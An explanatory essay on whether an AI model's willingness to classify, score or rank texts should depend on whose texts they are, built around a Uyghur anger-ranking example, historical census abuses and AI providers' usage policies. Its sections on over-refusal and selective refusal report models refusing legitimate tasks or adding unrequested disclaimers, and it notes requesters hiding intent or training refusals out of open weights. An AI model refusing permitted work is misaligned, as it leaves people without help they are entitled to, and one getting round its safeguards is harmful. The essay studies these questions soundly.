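# Should an AI model's help depend on which people are being analysed?

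## The same task aimed at different people

People often use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for clerical work like sorting messages, translating text and marking whether a customer sounds pleased. Most of this work is harmless. But applying the same tasks to the writings of a group that a government wants to suppress can produce a list of people to arrest. Such tasks are *dual-use*, meaning that the same steps can serve legitimate or harmful ends.

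The *analysed population* is the people whose names, words, images or records a model has to process. The *requester* is the person or body that asks for the help and will use the output. *Population-conditioned help* means that a model helps with a task when it concerns one analysed population, but limits or refuses the same task when it concerns another. People disagree about whether models should work this way and whether they could do so reliably.

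### What comes out of the model

Classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook). A spam filter is a classifier with two labels. Sentiment analysis also classifies texts, by whether the writer is positive or negative about something, such as a restaurant, a candidate or a political action. Emotion scoring gives a number for each emotion instead of a positive or negative label. Translation produces a new text in another language, which someone may then classify.

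A language model does all of this by predicting words. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user's text is the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting works because answers are probable continuations of questions, and that developers strengthen the effect by training the model on many instructions paired with responses. Their examples include requests to translate a question about a flight into Chinese and to label the sentiment of a lukewarm remark about a film. Neither job needs a separate tool. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which only describe the task, from few-shot prompts, which add some worked examples.

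Until about 2019, the usual way to classify texts was to label a set of them by hand and train a classifier on it. The classifier returned the most probable class for any text it received and had no way to refuse. A prompted language model can refuse because it responds in text, which can contain either a label or a refusal.

In automated use, a refusal may be hard to notice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection used to test classifiers, reproduces its prompts in full. They list sixteen categories, tell the model to answer with only a category name, and then give the document. Software checks the reply against the list and counts anything that doesn't match as an error, so a refusal would be counted as an error too. The audit also compared prompts that define the categories differently, since a name alone doesn't determine what belongs in a category. Whoever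 writes the prompt decides that, and the decision matters more for a category like "extremist" than for one like "invoice".

### One pipeline, three requests

A pipeline is a chain of programs that run without anyone watching each step. One might collect posts along with their authors' account names, then send each post to a language model and ask how angry the writer is, on a scale from 0 (no anger) to 3 (a high degree of anger). *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an entry in a research competition on detecting emotion, used a prompt with this scale. Ordinary code then averages each author's scores and sorts the authors from angriest to calmest. An author whose posts score 3, 2 and 1 averages 2 and ranks above one whose posts score 0, 1 and 0.

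Three requesters want it.

| Requester | Analysed population | What happens to the authors at the top |
|---|---|---|
| An airline | Customers who wrote reviews | A service agent apologises, perhaps with a voucher |
| A regional police bureau in China | People who post in Uyghur | Officers question or detain them |
| A diaspora charity | People who post in Uyghur (the same posts) | A counsellor gets in touch |

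Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of north-western China, whom Chinese authorities have reportedly kept under close surveillance. The bureau and the charity can send identical posts with an identical prompt and get back identical numbers. The analysed population therefore distinguishes the bureau from the airline but not from the charity. The model never handles the ranking. Each call contains one post and a request for one digit, unless the requester adds more.

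The charity's request makes some sense. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) puts rating emotion intensity in the same family of tasks as detecting stress and grading the severity of depression. One of its sample texts comes from someone whose eyes had gone watery and who felt scared and lost, and it is labelled 3 for fear, 2 for sadness and 1 for surprise. The charity hopes to find roughly this kind of person. Anger is a cruder sign of distress than fear or sadness, but a counsellor with thousands of posts and no other way to sort them might well use it.

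The evidence on whether the technology is good enough for a language like Uyghur is indirect. *CUTE* (2025), a project to build training text for Chinese minority languages, reports that Uyghur and Tibetan together have more than 20 million users in China. Its human judges rated machine translations of 500 Chinese texts into each language and found the quality high in both, much as it was for English. A police bureau or a charity would more often need translation out of Uyghur, which the project did not test.

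Scoring anger is hard, at least for the models of 2025. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tested four models on Persian social media posts, and their F1 scores were 0.67 to 0.72 for anger, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for fear. F1 combines precision (the share of posts labelled angry that really are) with recall (the share of angry posts that the model finds), and 1 is perfect. For anger, precision was lower than recall, and the models often labelled posts angry when they weren't. Newer models may do better, but an error of this kind moves calm people up the ranking, and the consequences for them depend on who holds the list. The airline sends an apology to someone who wasn't upset, the charity makes an awkward phone call, and the bureau sends officers to someone's door.

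### Who asks, who is in the data, who pays

People discussing whether a model should help "for Uyghurs" tend to conflate the identities of the requester, the people being analysed, and the people the output helps or harms.

A request often comes from several parties at once. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three "principals" whom the model is supposed to help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users of those products. If a software contractor builds the police bureau's pipeline, the contractor is the operator and the bureau's officers are the end users, though the account may carry only the contractor's name. The people being analysed are not principals, because they made no request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes preventing serious harm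 "to users or others" among its aims. The people who wrote the posts fall under "others", as does everyone else who isn't a user.

The people who bear the consequences form a third group, which overlaps with the other two. The airline's ranking affects its customers and the check-in clerk they name in complaints. The bureau's ranking can affect an author's parents, who posted nothing. Sometimes the person asking, the person analysed and the person affected are the same, as when a Uyghur student abroad wants help translating her own diary. A rule based on the analysed population treats her request and the bureau's alike unless another factor distinguishes them.

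A request can also pick out a group without naming it. A *sensitive attribute* is a trait, such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or political opinion, whose exposure can put a person at risk. Jurafsky and Martin describe language identification, a routine form of classification, as the first step in most language-processing pipelines. Identifying a post's language as English reveals little about the writer, but identifying it as Uyghur comes close to revealing the writer's ethnicity, even if the word "Uyghur" never appears in the prompt.

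### What counts as persecution

The legal definition of persecution comes from the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), the 1998 treaty that set up the court. Article 7 lists persecution among the crimes against humanity and defines it as an "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights" that breaches international law and is carried out because of the group's identity. The grounds are political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender, plus any others that international law universally recognises as impermissible. The list does not name sexual orientation.

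To convict, the court must also find that the persecution was connected with another act in the same article, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment, or with another crime within the court's jurisdiction. The persecution must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows or furthers "a State or organizational policy". These conditions determine whom the court may punish. They aren't needed for thinking about a request to a language model, where *persecution* can mean the intentional and severe denial of basic rights to people because of the group they belong to, even if no tribunal has ruled on it.

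Under this definition, whether a group is persecuted depends on what a state or an organisation does to it, which varies from place to place, rather than on any property of the group itself. A Uyghur in Munich may share a language, a religion and a surname with a cousin in Kashgar, but Germany has no policy of stripping Uyghurs of their rights. We can't fully answer whether Uyghurs are persecuted without specifying where and by whom, and a change of government can alter the answer for any group. This makes it hard to give a model a fixed list of protected populations. The language of a post is also easier to identify than its author's location, and a batch collected from the open internet may mix authors in both cities.

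Scoring a post for anger becomes part of persecution only through what the requester does next, and the model usually has no information about that.

### Where help can stop

Suppose the company that provides the model doesn't want it to help the police bureau. The company can act in four places, with different information available at each.

The model itself can refuse. Developers train it to do so in a stage called preference alignment, in which they show it pairs of answers to the same prompt and push it toward the preferred one. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a question about how to embezzle money, with one reply that declines and another that starts explaining. Whether the model refuses depends on what is in the conversation, which in the pipeline is a sentence of Uyghur and a request for a digit. Unless the bureau identifies itself, the model cannot tell it from the charity.

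A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens what goes into or comes out of the main model. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish these external safeguards from refusals that come from the model's own training. They describe filters as flexible to deploy but not very effective, and say they require extra computation. Customers can adjust some filters. Khorramrouz and Levy, for example, ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once with its safety settings off and once with them blocking only high-probability harm. A provider could set a filter to block every request that contains Uyghur script, but it would block the charity's requests as well as the bureau's.

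*Account-level enforcement* means the provider acts against a customer because of a pattern of use. The provider can learn nothing from one post scored for anger, but it can learn quite a lot when an account submits forty thousand posts a night, all in Uyghur, and also asks for the authors' home addresses. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post carried by the news site The AI Brief, that it may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop new ones from opening. This draws on far more evidence than a single conversation holds, but it happens only after the model has scored some of the posts.

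The contract comes first. A provider can refuse to sell to a police bureau, or can sell on terms that forbid certain uses. Most customers don't negotiate and just accept a *usage policy*, the provider's published rules on what customers may do with its models. A contract can directly address who the customer is and what the work is for, information that is missing from a prompt that asks for a digit. But it relies on the customer being honest and on somebody checking.

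All four assume that the model runs on the provider's machines. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware. A bureau with its own servers has no account for a provider to close, and it can leave out any filter it doesn't want. The only remaining limits are the model's trained refusal, which people who hold the weights can try to train away, and whatever terms came with the download.

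### Refusing too much, and refusing unevenly

*Over-refusal*, also called false refusal, means declining a legitimate request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Training a model to refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces the test sets that measure over-refusal from XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, to OR-Bench, with 80,000. According to the XSTest paper, much of the problem comes from models reacting to alarming words instead of to the request.

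Explaining oneself does not always help. In the same work on legal prompts, small models running on local machines refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority. The work also cites a similarly surprising result in cybersecurity, where stating explicit authorisation raised refusals. A charity that opens with a paragraph about its mission might do worse than one that sends only the posts.

The form of the prompt also affects how often models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models on judging whether texts were offensive, a classification task. When the prompt didn't specify a format for the answer, Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta, falsely refused about 74% of the time. Models generally refused less when the prompt required a set format. Automated pipelines routinely use such prompts, so a person asking in a chat window may get more refusals than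 a pipeline would.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. Khorramrouz and Levy use a middle category, partial refusal, for answers that do the task but add disclaimers or ethical remarks. If the software in the charity's pipeline expects only a digit, an added disclaimer could make the answer as unusable as a full refusal.

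How much over-refusal a blanket rule causes depends on the *base rate*, the share of requests of a given kind that are harmful. Suppose 1,000 requesters want Uyghur posts scored for anger and 50 of them are persecutors. Refusing everyone stops the 50 and turns away 950 others. If 900 were persecutors, the same rule would turn away 100 others. Counting requests is not enough to judge the rule, though, because one police bureau may process more posts than all the charities together and do far worse things with them.

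*Selective refusal* means refusing the same kind of request at different rates depending on the group it concerns. Khorramrouz and Levy tested for it by writing prompts with a blank for the group's name and filling it with one group after another. In their opening example, a model declines to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but then supplies some about French people. *No for Some, Yes for Others* instead varied the persona in the prompt. This tests how models respond to the person asking, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

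Khorramrouz and Levy's prompts were hateful whichever group filled the blank, so a well-behaved model would have refused them all. No single response is right for every request to score anger. A model that scored the airline's reviews but declined the charity's posts would be refusing selectively, whether its developer meant this to protect Uyghurs or had never considered them.

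## The ethical arguments for and against considering the population

Governments sorted people by religion and ethnicity long before software could analyse text, often using records kept for ordinary purposes such as taxation and public health. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) list ten cases, six of them from the Holocaust, in which population data contributed to a major human rights abuse or statisticians tried to build systems that would very likely have done so.

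### Registers and censuses

Dutch officials built their population register before the German occupation. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the statistics bureau, reported that it would follow each person from birth to death. He expected it to simplify town administration and help social research. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who then ran the registration office, had adapted it into special registers of Jews and Roma. Together with the matching identity cards, these helped the occupiers find people to deport.

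About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France, but the countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Seltzer and Anderson make a better comparison within the Netherlands. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere lived under the same occupation but died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, had avoided registering.

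The United States Census Bureau published its first special count of people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it produced figures for each census tract, and it later gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the internment. Seltzer and Anderson call figures this detailed *mesodata*. Soldiers can use them to decide which streets to search, even though they don't include names. As of 2001, historians had no definitive evidence that the bureau had also released individual records.

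In Rwanda in the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration used a register to help fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose until then. The register and its identity cards outlasted colonial rule. Local offices sent the capital monthly counts by ethnicity until the genocide began in April 1994, and the killers used information from the system to plan and carry out the genocide. Seltzer and Anderson caution that, when they wrote, nobody had described the system's role in detail.

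The historical argument for considering the analysed population is that the clerks in these cases were doing ordinary work. They counted people, sorted them and wrote down addresses, and a clerk who deliberately ignored which group a column described would have filled it in like any other. But a conscientious Dutch clerk in 1938 would have seen no reason to refuse, because his government was not using the register to persecute anyone and the danger came with a later change of government.

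Leaving such data out also has drawbacks. After the war the Dutch removed religion from both the census and the register, but in the United States and Britain advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed ethnic statistics, because programmes to redress discrimination depend on them. Prosecutors have also used population data as evidence of human rights abuses.

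### A classifier that finds sympathisers

Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2019), in *Voice for the Voiceless*, sorted texts to protect the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 600,000 Rohingya had fled Myanmar since August 2017. Online discussion of them was largely hostile, and few could take part in it. The researchers wanted to find comments defending the Rohingya so that moderators could pin or highlight them.

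The researchers collected 263,482 YouTube comments from 5,153 videos and kept the 138,978 in English. Of 300 comments picked at random, only 32 were supportive, too few to train a classifier. They then converted each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings were close together, and looked up the nearest neighbours of six supportive examples. About a third of those neighbours were supportive. Further rounds of labelling produced 2,790 comments, split about evenly between supportive and not. When they ran the classifier on comments outside its training data, human annotators judged 88 of its 100 highest-scoring picks to be supportive.

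In a small study at the end of the paper, the researchers averaged each user's comments into a profile, then looked for users whose profiles resembled those of known sympathisers. In a sample of 300 comments by these users, 35% supported the Rohingya, more than three times the rate in a random sample. The researchers present this as another way to find rare comments and do not discuss misuse. Their definition of a "supportive" comment includes condemning the oppressor, so an intelligence officer in Myanmar could follow the same steps to list people who accuse the army of atrocities. One comment that the classifier picked out with high confidence was in broken English, and the researchers suspected that its author was Rohingya.

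A moderator and an intelligence officer would want the same output here, much as the charity and the police bureau wanted the same ranking of Uyghur posts. A rule against sorting texts written by Rohingya people would not stop the moderator or the officer, since most of the commenters were not Rohingya, while a rule against sorting any texts about the Rohingya would stop them both.

### Dual use in language research

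*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) brought the term "dual use" into language research. Its examples include methods for working out who wrote a historical text, which can also unmask political dissenters, and classifiers that decode slang, which can also help censors. People's writing contains clues to who they are, so with suitable training data, a developer can turn a system that guesses age or gender into one that guesses religion or sexual orientation by changing what it predicts. Hovy and Spruit suggest that developers ask whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. They doubt that individual researchers can do much about dual use and call for a concerted effort by the field.

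Some systems are troubling even when people use them as intended. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, examined a 2019 system that predicts prison terms from Chinese court records. They object mainly to its primary use, saying that algorithms arguably should have no part in decisions about human freedom. They also note that the dataset's makers removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify people from ethnic minorities.

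Leins and colleagues are more comfortable with a dataset for predicting when the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, which they call more clearly aligned with "social good". Both projects predict court outcomes from case documents, but the defendants in the Chinese records are individuals facing prison, whereas those in Strasbourg are states. So this judgement does depend on who is in the data, but on their power rather than their ethnicity. Powerful people can also be protected, as in France, where Leins and colleagues say the law forbids the algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

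For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology. They ran an anonymous online form from April to June 2022 and advertised it on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished, mostly academics in Europe and North America. Three worked in Asia and one in Africa. Among those who finished, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. People who care about the subject are more likely to finish a survey on it, so the field as a whole probably thinks about dual use less than these respondents do. The researchers used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions, including whether anyone could use the work for surveillance or to oppress marginalised groups.

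Not everyone accepts the premise. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, surveyed 23 researchers, two of whom saw little point in the exercise. One compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, all of which a creative person can misuse. Another respondent said that nobody forces people to use AI. Van Miltenburg replied that people who don't use it may still suffer from what others do with it. This applies to a person whose Uyghur post someone else analyses with AI.

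The comparison with a hammer works as an argument against banning text classification altogether, but it is a weaker argument for helping with any particular request. A shopkeeper who sells hammers can still refuse to sell one to a customer who says whom he plans to hit with it.

### Two disputes about faces

In 2017 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that software could tell gay people from straight people in photographs, using 35,326 images from a dating website. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software identified the gay man 81% of the time, and 91% of the time with five photos of each man. Two large American gay rights organisations called the research junk science. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the American Psychological Association, whose journal had accepted the paper, ordered an extra ethics review before publication.

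In *Author Note*, a defence last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang say that they found their results disturbing and published them as a warning. They used off-the-shelf tools and public data, so in their view they gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. They add that privacy cannot be guaranteed anyway, and that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on tolerance and human rights.

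In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell disputed the science. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that seven yes-or-no questions about things like eyeshadow, hair length and glasses could identify the lesbian in a pair of women about 70% of the time, close to the software's 71% from one photo. They argue that the software was probably detecting grooming and camera angles rather than face shape.

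This matters for the science, but much less for someone living under a government that punishes gay sex, because police can arrest the men a classifier picks out even if it relies on their glasses. In Kosinski and Wang's illustration, a classifier of this quality selects the 100 men it rates most likely to be gay from a group of 1,000, of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 selected, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. A persecutor using that list would find gay men far more often than by chance, and would also endanger the 53 straight men.

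The second dispute concerns a 2018 paper on recognising ethnicity from faces. The researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a university in north-eastern China. According to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an investigation by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, they identified ethnicity with 78% accuracy from the most informative area of the face. The publisher, Wiley, defended the paper in 2019, arguing that it was about a technology and not any application of it, and that face recognition research benefits from looking beyond white subjects.

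The second of those grounds would be a good reason to make ordinary face recognition work properly for Uyghurs. But the paper's authors wrote that the facial regions they had found suited only ethnicity recognition and were "not suitable for general face recognition". Coda Story, a news outlet, found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had applied the results directly, though the authors had suggested uses in border control and public security. Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineering professor who campaigned for a retraction, told IPVM that calling technology neutral was "moral disengagement".

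The institutions that did act gave other reasons. Curtin University in Australia found that its professor on the project had obtained neither informed consent nor ethics approval, and asked for a retraction. The journal's warning to readers, as given in *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), concerns when the authors actually took the photographs and whether they misdescribed the dataset. Both complaints would apply equally to photographs of Danish students, so the university and the publisher could object to the paper without saying whether China persecutes Uyghurs.

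### Identity as evidence

One defence of considering the population is that a group's identity is evidence about what the requester will probably do, though never a reason to refuse in itself. Few airlines, for example, would want to know which Uyghurs are angry, so a request to find out may come from someone who intends to target them. This is an inference about the requester and implies nothing else about Uyghurs.

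Take the earlier example of 1,000 requesters who want Uyghur posts scored for anger, of whom 50 are persecutors. Each requester has a 5% chance of being a persecutor, which is presumably far higher than for people who want hotel reviews scored. Suppose 45 of the 50 persecutors also ask for the posters' home addresses, as do 30 of the other 950 requesters. Among the 75 who ask for addresses, 60% are persecutors. Among the 925 who don't, about 0.5% are. These numbers are invented, but they show how a second fact can matter much more than the population does.

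If a group's identity is only evidence of possible persecution, other evidence should be able to outweigh it. A model that still refused when the evidence showed that the requester was a clinic in Munich would be treating the word "Uyghur" as a reason to refuse in itself. The argument also has to cover groups that no developer listed, if the other signs of persecution are present. Its practical weakness is that requesters can hide evidence. For example, a bureau that learns what triggers a refusal can leave addresses out of its request and look them up elsewhere.

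### Equal treatment

One argument against considering the population is that people deserve the same service whoever they are. If a model will translate a Danish diary but may refuse a Uyghur one, it gives worse service to the people it was supposed to protect. Hovy and Spruit reported in 2016 that language tools already worked less well for ethnic minorities, and protective refusals would add to that disadvantage.

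A defender can reply that the model applies the same principle to everyone, which is to help unless the expected harm is too great. The results differ for Danes and Uyghurs because their situations differ. The model gives everybody's safety equal weight, but the airline's passengers are in less danger.

That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the charity. Its counsellors lose a useful tool because of what a police force might do. The usual complaint against profiling is similar: it penalises innocent people for the crimes of others who resemble them in some respect. The complaint is stronger the less a requester can do about it. The charity loses only a few minutes if it can get help by explaining itself, but it loses the tool entirely if no explanation makes a difference.

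Researchers may notice the argument against considering the population more readily than the argument for it. According to *Case Study* (2020), a paper on applying duty-based ethics to language research, the field had come to use "ethics" mainly to refer to bias in its systems. A standard bias test would count a model's refusal to rank Uyghurs as a defect, because the model ranks every other group.

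### If someone else will help anyway

Kosinski and Wang defended their work partly by pointing out that anybody could already do what they had done. A provider can make the same argument about its model. If the police bureau can already download an open-weight model, a refusal achieves nothing and leaves the charity without help.

Seltzer and Anderson answer a similar point about safeguards for census data. They argue that persecutors without the data are likely to work less efficiently, which can save lives, even though few safeguards are absolute and the abuse may go ahead anyway. Refugees who stayed off the Dutch register were more likely to survive, although this did not stop the deportations.

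So what matters is how much of the harm a refusal averts. A simple model puts this together with the other quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a request serves persecution, *b* the benefit of helping a legitimate requester, *h* the harm done with a persecutor's request, and *m* the share of that harm which refusing would avert. Helping is better when

(1 − *p*)*b* > *p* · *m* · *h*

The left side is the benefit that a refusal would be expected to destroy, and the right side is the harm that it would be expected to prevent. Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

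*p* < *b* / (*b* + *mh*)

Suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm is 1,000. If refusing prevents a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If refusing prevents a thousandth of the harm, it rises to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real language model.

Among the 1,000 requesters, with *p* at 5%, refusing everybody loses 950 units of benefit. It prevents 5,000 units of harm if *m* is 0.1, but only 50 if *m* is 0.001. Two people who agree on how bad persecution is and how common it is among requesters can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether the bureau has a good alternative. In this example, they would agree if they knew whether the requester wants addresses, since 60% is above both thresholds and 0.5% is below both.

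The availability argument may also apply to the charity. If it too can go elsewhere, refusing it does less damage than the formula assumes. If refusal prevented only a thousandth of the harm and destroyed only a thousandth of the benefit, the two fractions would cancel out and the threshold would fall to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The better version of the argument for helping is that refusal would hinder the charity more than the bureau, because in practice a police force can probably afford its own servers and engineers more easily than a small charity can.

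This reasoning also creates a problem when every provider uses it. Each of ten equally good providers can truthfully say that its own refusal would change almost nothing, even though a refusal by all ten might change a lot.

A model can also give partial help. For example, it could count the posts in a region that express distress without naming the people who wrote them. A charity deciding where to open an office might need only that count, which would be much less useful to a police force than a ranked list of names. If giving only totals cut the harm from 1,000 to 10, the threshold with *m* at 0.1 would rise from about 1% to 50%. But Seltzer and Anderson's block maps show that totals can still be dangerous when they cover small areas.

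### Complicity

Some people will think this arithmetic is incomplete because, in their view, helping a persecutor is wrong regardless of the difference it makes. They would say that a statistician who draws the map for an internment has done wrong even if a colleague would otherwise have drawn it just as well.

In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, officials seemed to help less from ideology, patriotism or fear than from bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. Several were well-regarded experts who saw a chance to build the systems they had always wanted. Seltzer and Anderson warn that these cases may not be typical. Still, the pattern should trouble a developer who trains a model to be as helpful as possible, because eagerness to do the job well was a large part of what went wrong.

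The usual reply is that a helper who doesn't know the purpose isn't complicit in it. Hovy and Spruit accept that researchers may not be directly responsible for unintended consequences, but still want them to speak up about what their work makes possible. Ignorance is a fair excuse for a model that sees one post and a request for one digit, but a weak one for a company that could have asked its customer what the posts were for. The people who decide how to train a model and whom to sell it to can be complicit, whether or not the model itself can be.

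The formula can accommodate this by adding a term *c* that counts against taking part and does not shrink when the persecutor has alternatives. The threshold becomes *b* / (*b* + *mh* + *c*). With *m* at 0.001 and *c* at 10, it falls from 50% to about 8%. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify knowingly helping a persecutor would set *c* extremely high, and would then have to refuse many charities because of a small risk. Most people who hold that view probably mean it to apply when the helper knows or strongly suspects the purpose, which makes complicity a reason to act on evidence rather than to refuse everyone.

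### Who decides that a state is persecuting

In a section titled "Who Decides Who Decides?", Leins and colleagues doubt that their field's main professional association should act as ethical gatekeeper, or that it has the resources to do so. A company that sells a language model has more money but no better claim to that role. Someone in California would be deciding which governments count as persecutors, and those governments would disagree. Myanmar's officials, for example, have repeatedly denied committing atrocities against the Rohingya.

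Defining dual use doesn't solve the problem. Kaffee and colleagues define it in terms of violence, which they separate from "sanction", meaning violence that those in power perceive as justified. They presumably want to exclude ordinary penalties for breaking the law. But persecuting states usually pass laws first, and by this wording a detention that the Chinese authorities consider justified would be a sanction, so the government whose conduct is in question decides whether the definition covers it.

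A company could wait for courts or international bodies to rule. This would spare it from making its own political judgements, but such rulings tend to come late, and a company that declines to judge is still choosing to help. A list of known persecutors would also not have included the United States Census Bureau in 1942 or the Dutch register in 1938.

A model may be able to make fewer such judgements about governments. It can treat a police force's request to rank named individuals by ethnicity and mood as dangerous in any country, without first assessing that country's government. This approach would have caught a request for a list of Japanese Americans. The state still matters, because the likelihood and severity of the harm depend on it, but the model could use reports about a government as evidence without having to reach a verdict on it.

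### Four candidate rules

These arguments point toward different rules, four of which cover most of the ground.

- A: Ignore the population. The model treats a request about Uyghurs as it would treat the same request about airline passengers. It can still refuse tasks that are harmful whoever they concern.
- B: Refuse profiling of listed groups. The developer keeps a list, and the model won't score, rank or identify members of any group on it.
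- C: Treat the population as one signal. The model weighs it together with the stated purpose, the requester's power over the people analysed, and whether the output singles out individuals.
- D: Keep the model neutral and control customers. The model behaves as under A, and the provider decides whom to sell to, investigates suspicious accounts and closes them.

| Rule | Uyghur posts with only a request for a digit | Police openly ask for a ranking of angry Uyghurs by name | A charity asks for the same ranking and explains why |
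|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helps | Helps if it would rank airline passengers for police | Helps |
| B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| C | Falls back on the base rate | Refuses | Probably helps |
| D | Helps | Helps if the provider accepted the police as a customer | Helps |

Rule A is predictable and denies nobody service because of their group. Its weakness is that a model following it can act like a clerk who fills in a column without reading the heading. Having the model refuse to rank anyone for the police could improve the rule, but it would also prevent the model from helping a detective sort threats sent to a politician.

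Rule B is easy to state and audit, and it would have some effect even on a bureau that sends bare posts. But under this rule the model would refuse the charity no matter what it says, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Seltzer and Anderson note that persecutors have sometimes targeted groups as broad as city dwellers or people who can read, which no list would have included in advance. A narrow definition of profiling would at least let the Uyghur student get her diary translated.

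Rule C fits the arguments best. It uses identity as evidence, gives the charity a way to earn help, and doesn't need an official list of persecutors. It is also the hardest to carry out. The model has to judge purposes from what requesters tell it, and a police contractor can claim to be a charity. Small changes in wording may change the answer, which would make the rule unfair in a new way. When a request contains only a post and asks for a digit, the model has almost no evidence of the requester's purpose.

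Rule D leaves the decision to the provider, which has more information, but it cannot constrain users of open-weight models. It also relies on a company to turn down paying customers, including governments, even when doing so is unpopular. Seltzer and Anderson found that even legal protections for census data failed under such pressure. The United States set aside its census confidentiality rules in both world wars, and in 1942 the census director was willing to ignore them before Congress had changed the law.

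A provider could combine C and D. The model would refuse when it finds good reason in a conversation, and the company would check customers who send large volumes of bare text. The police bureau would then have to deceive both the model and the company, but the charity might have to explain itself to both.

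## What AI developers' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish both usage policies for customers and long documents on how their models should behave. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) treats the two separately because they often cover different things. For example, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding customers to generate rude text. Developers also publish model cards, which may list uses they consider out of scope but aren't enforceable contracts.

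The police bureau that asks a model to score Uyghur posts for anger can therefore break a usage policy even if the model has no reason to refuse and returns a score.

### Watching people

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on surveillance. The current version is dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Customers may not target or track people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies whether the bureau collected the posts last year or reads them as they appear. Customers also may not use the models for predictive policing, to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to identify content for a government to censor.

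Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's usage rules to agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. Its examples of forbidden uses include profiling people by their protected attributes.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, put more weight on the customer's line of work. Customers must get OpenAI's approval before using the models for law enforcement, intelligence or national security. This rule covers the purpose as well as the agency, so the bureau couldn't avoid it by hiring a contractor. OpenAI also forbids all customers from monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation.

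The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* bans ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, has a single line against anything that "tracks or monitors people without their consent".

Meta's undated *Acceptable Use Policy* for its open-weight Llama 3 models bans espionage and harassment but has no general rule on surveillance. For Horizon, its virtual-reality platform, Meta does forbid developers who handle user data to use it for surveillance, and that rule mentions groups as well as individuals.

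### Sorting people and treating them worse

OpenAI forbids customers to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or a voice). Its examples are "social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". The rule doesn't list the sensitive attributes, so it could protect a group that nobody thought of in advance, but customers have to guess which attributes it covers.

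Microsoft's examples of sensitive attributes include gender, race, nationality and religion. Its older code, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, prohibited customers from inferring these attributes only when they used images or video. The current code has no such limit, so it also covers working out from someone's posts that she is Uyghur. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records in a June entry that the code also applies to other companies' models on its Azure cloud service.

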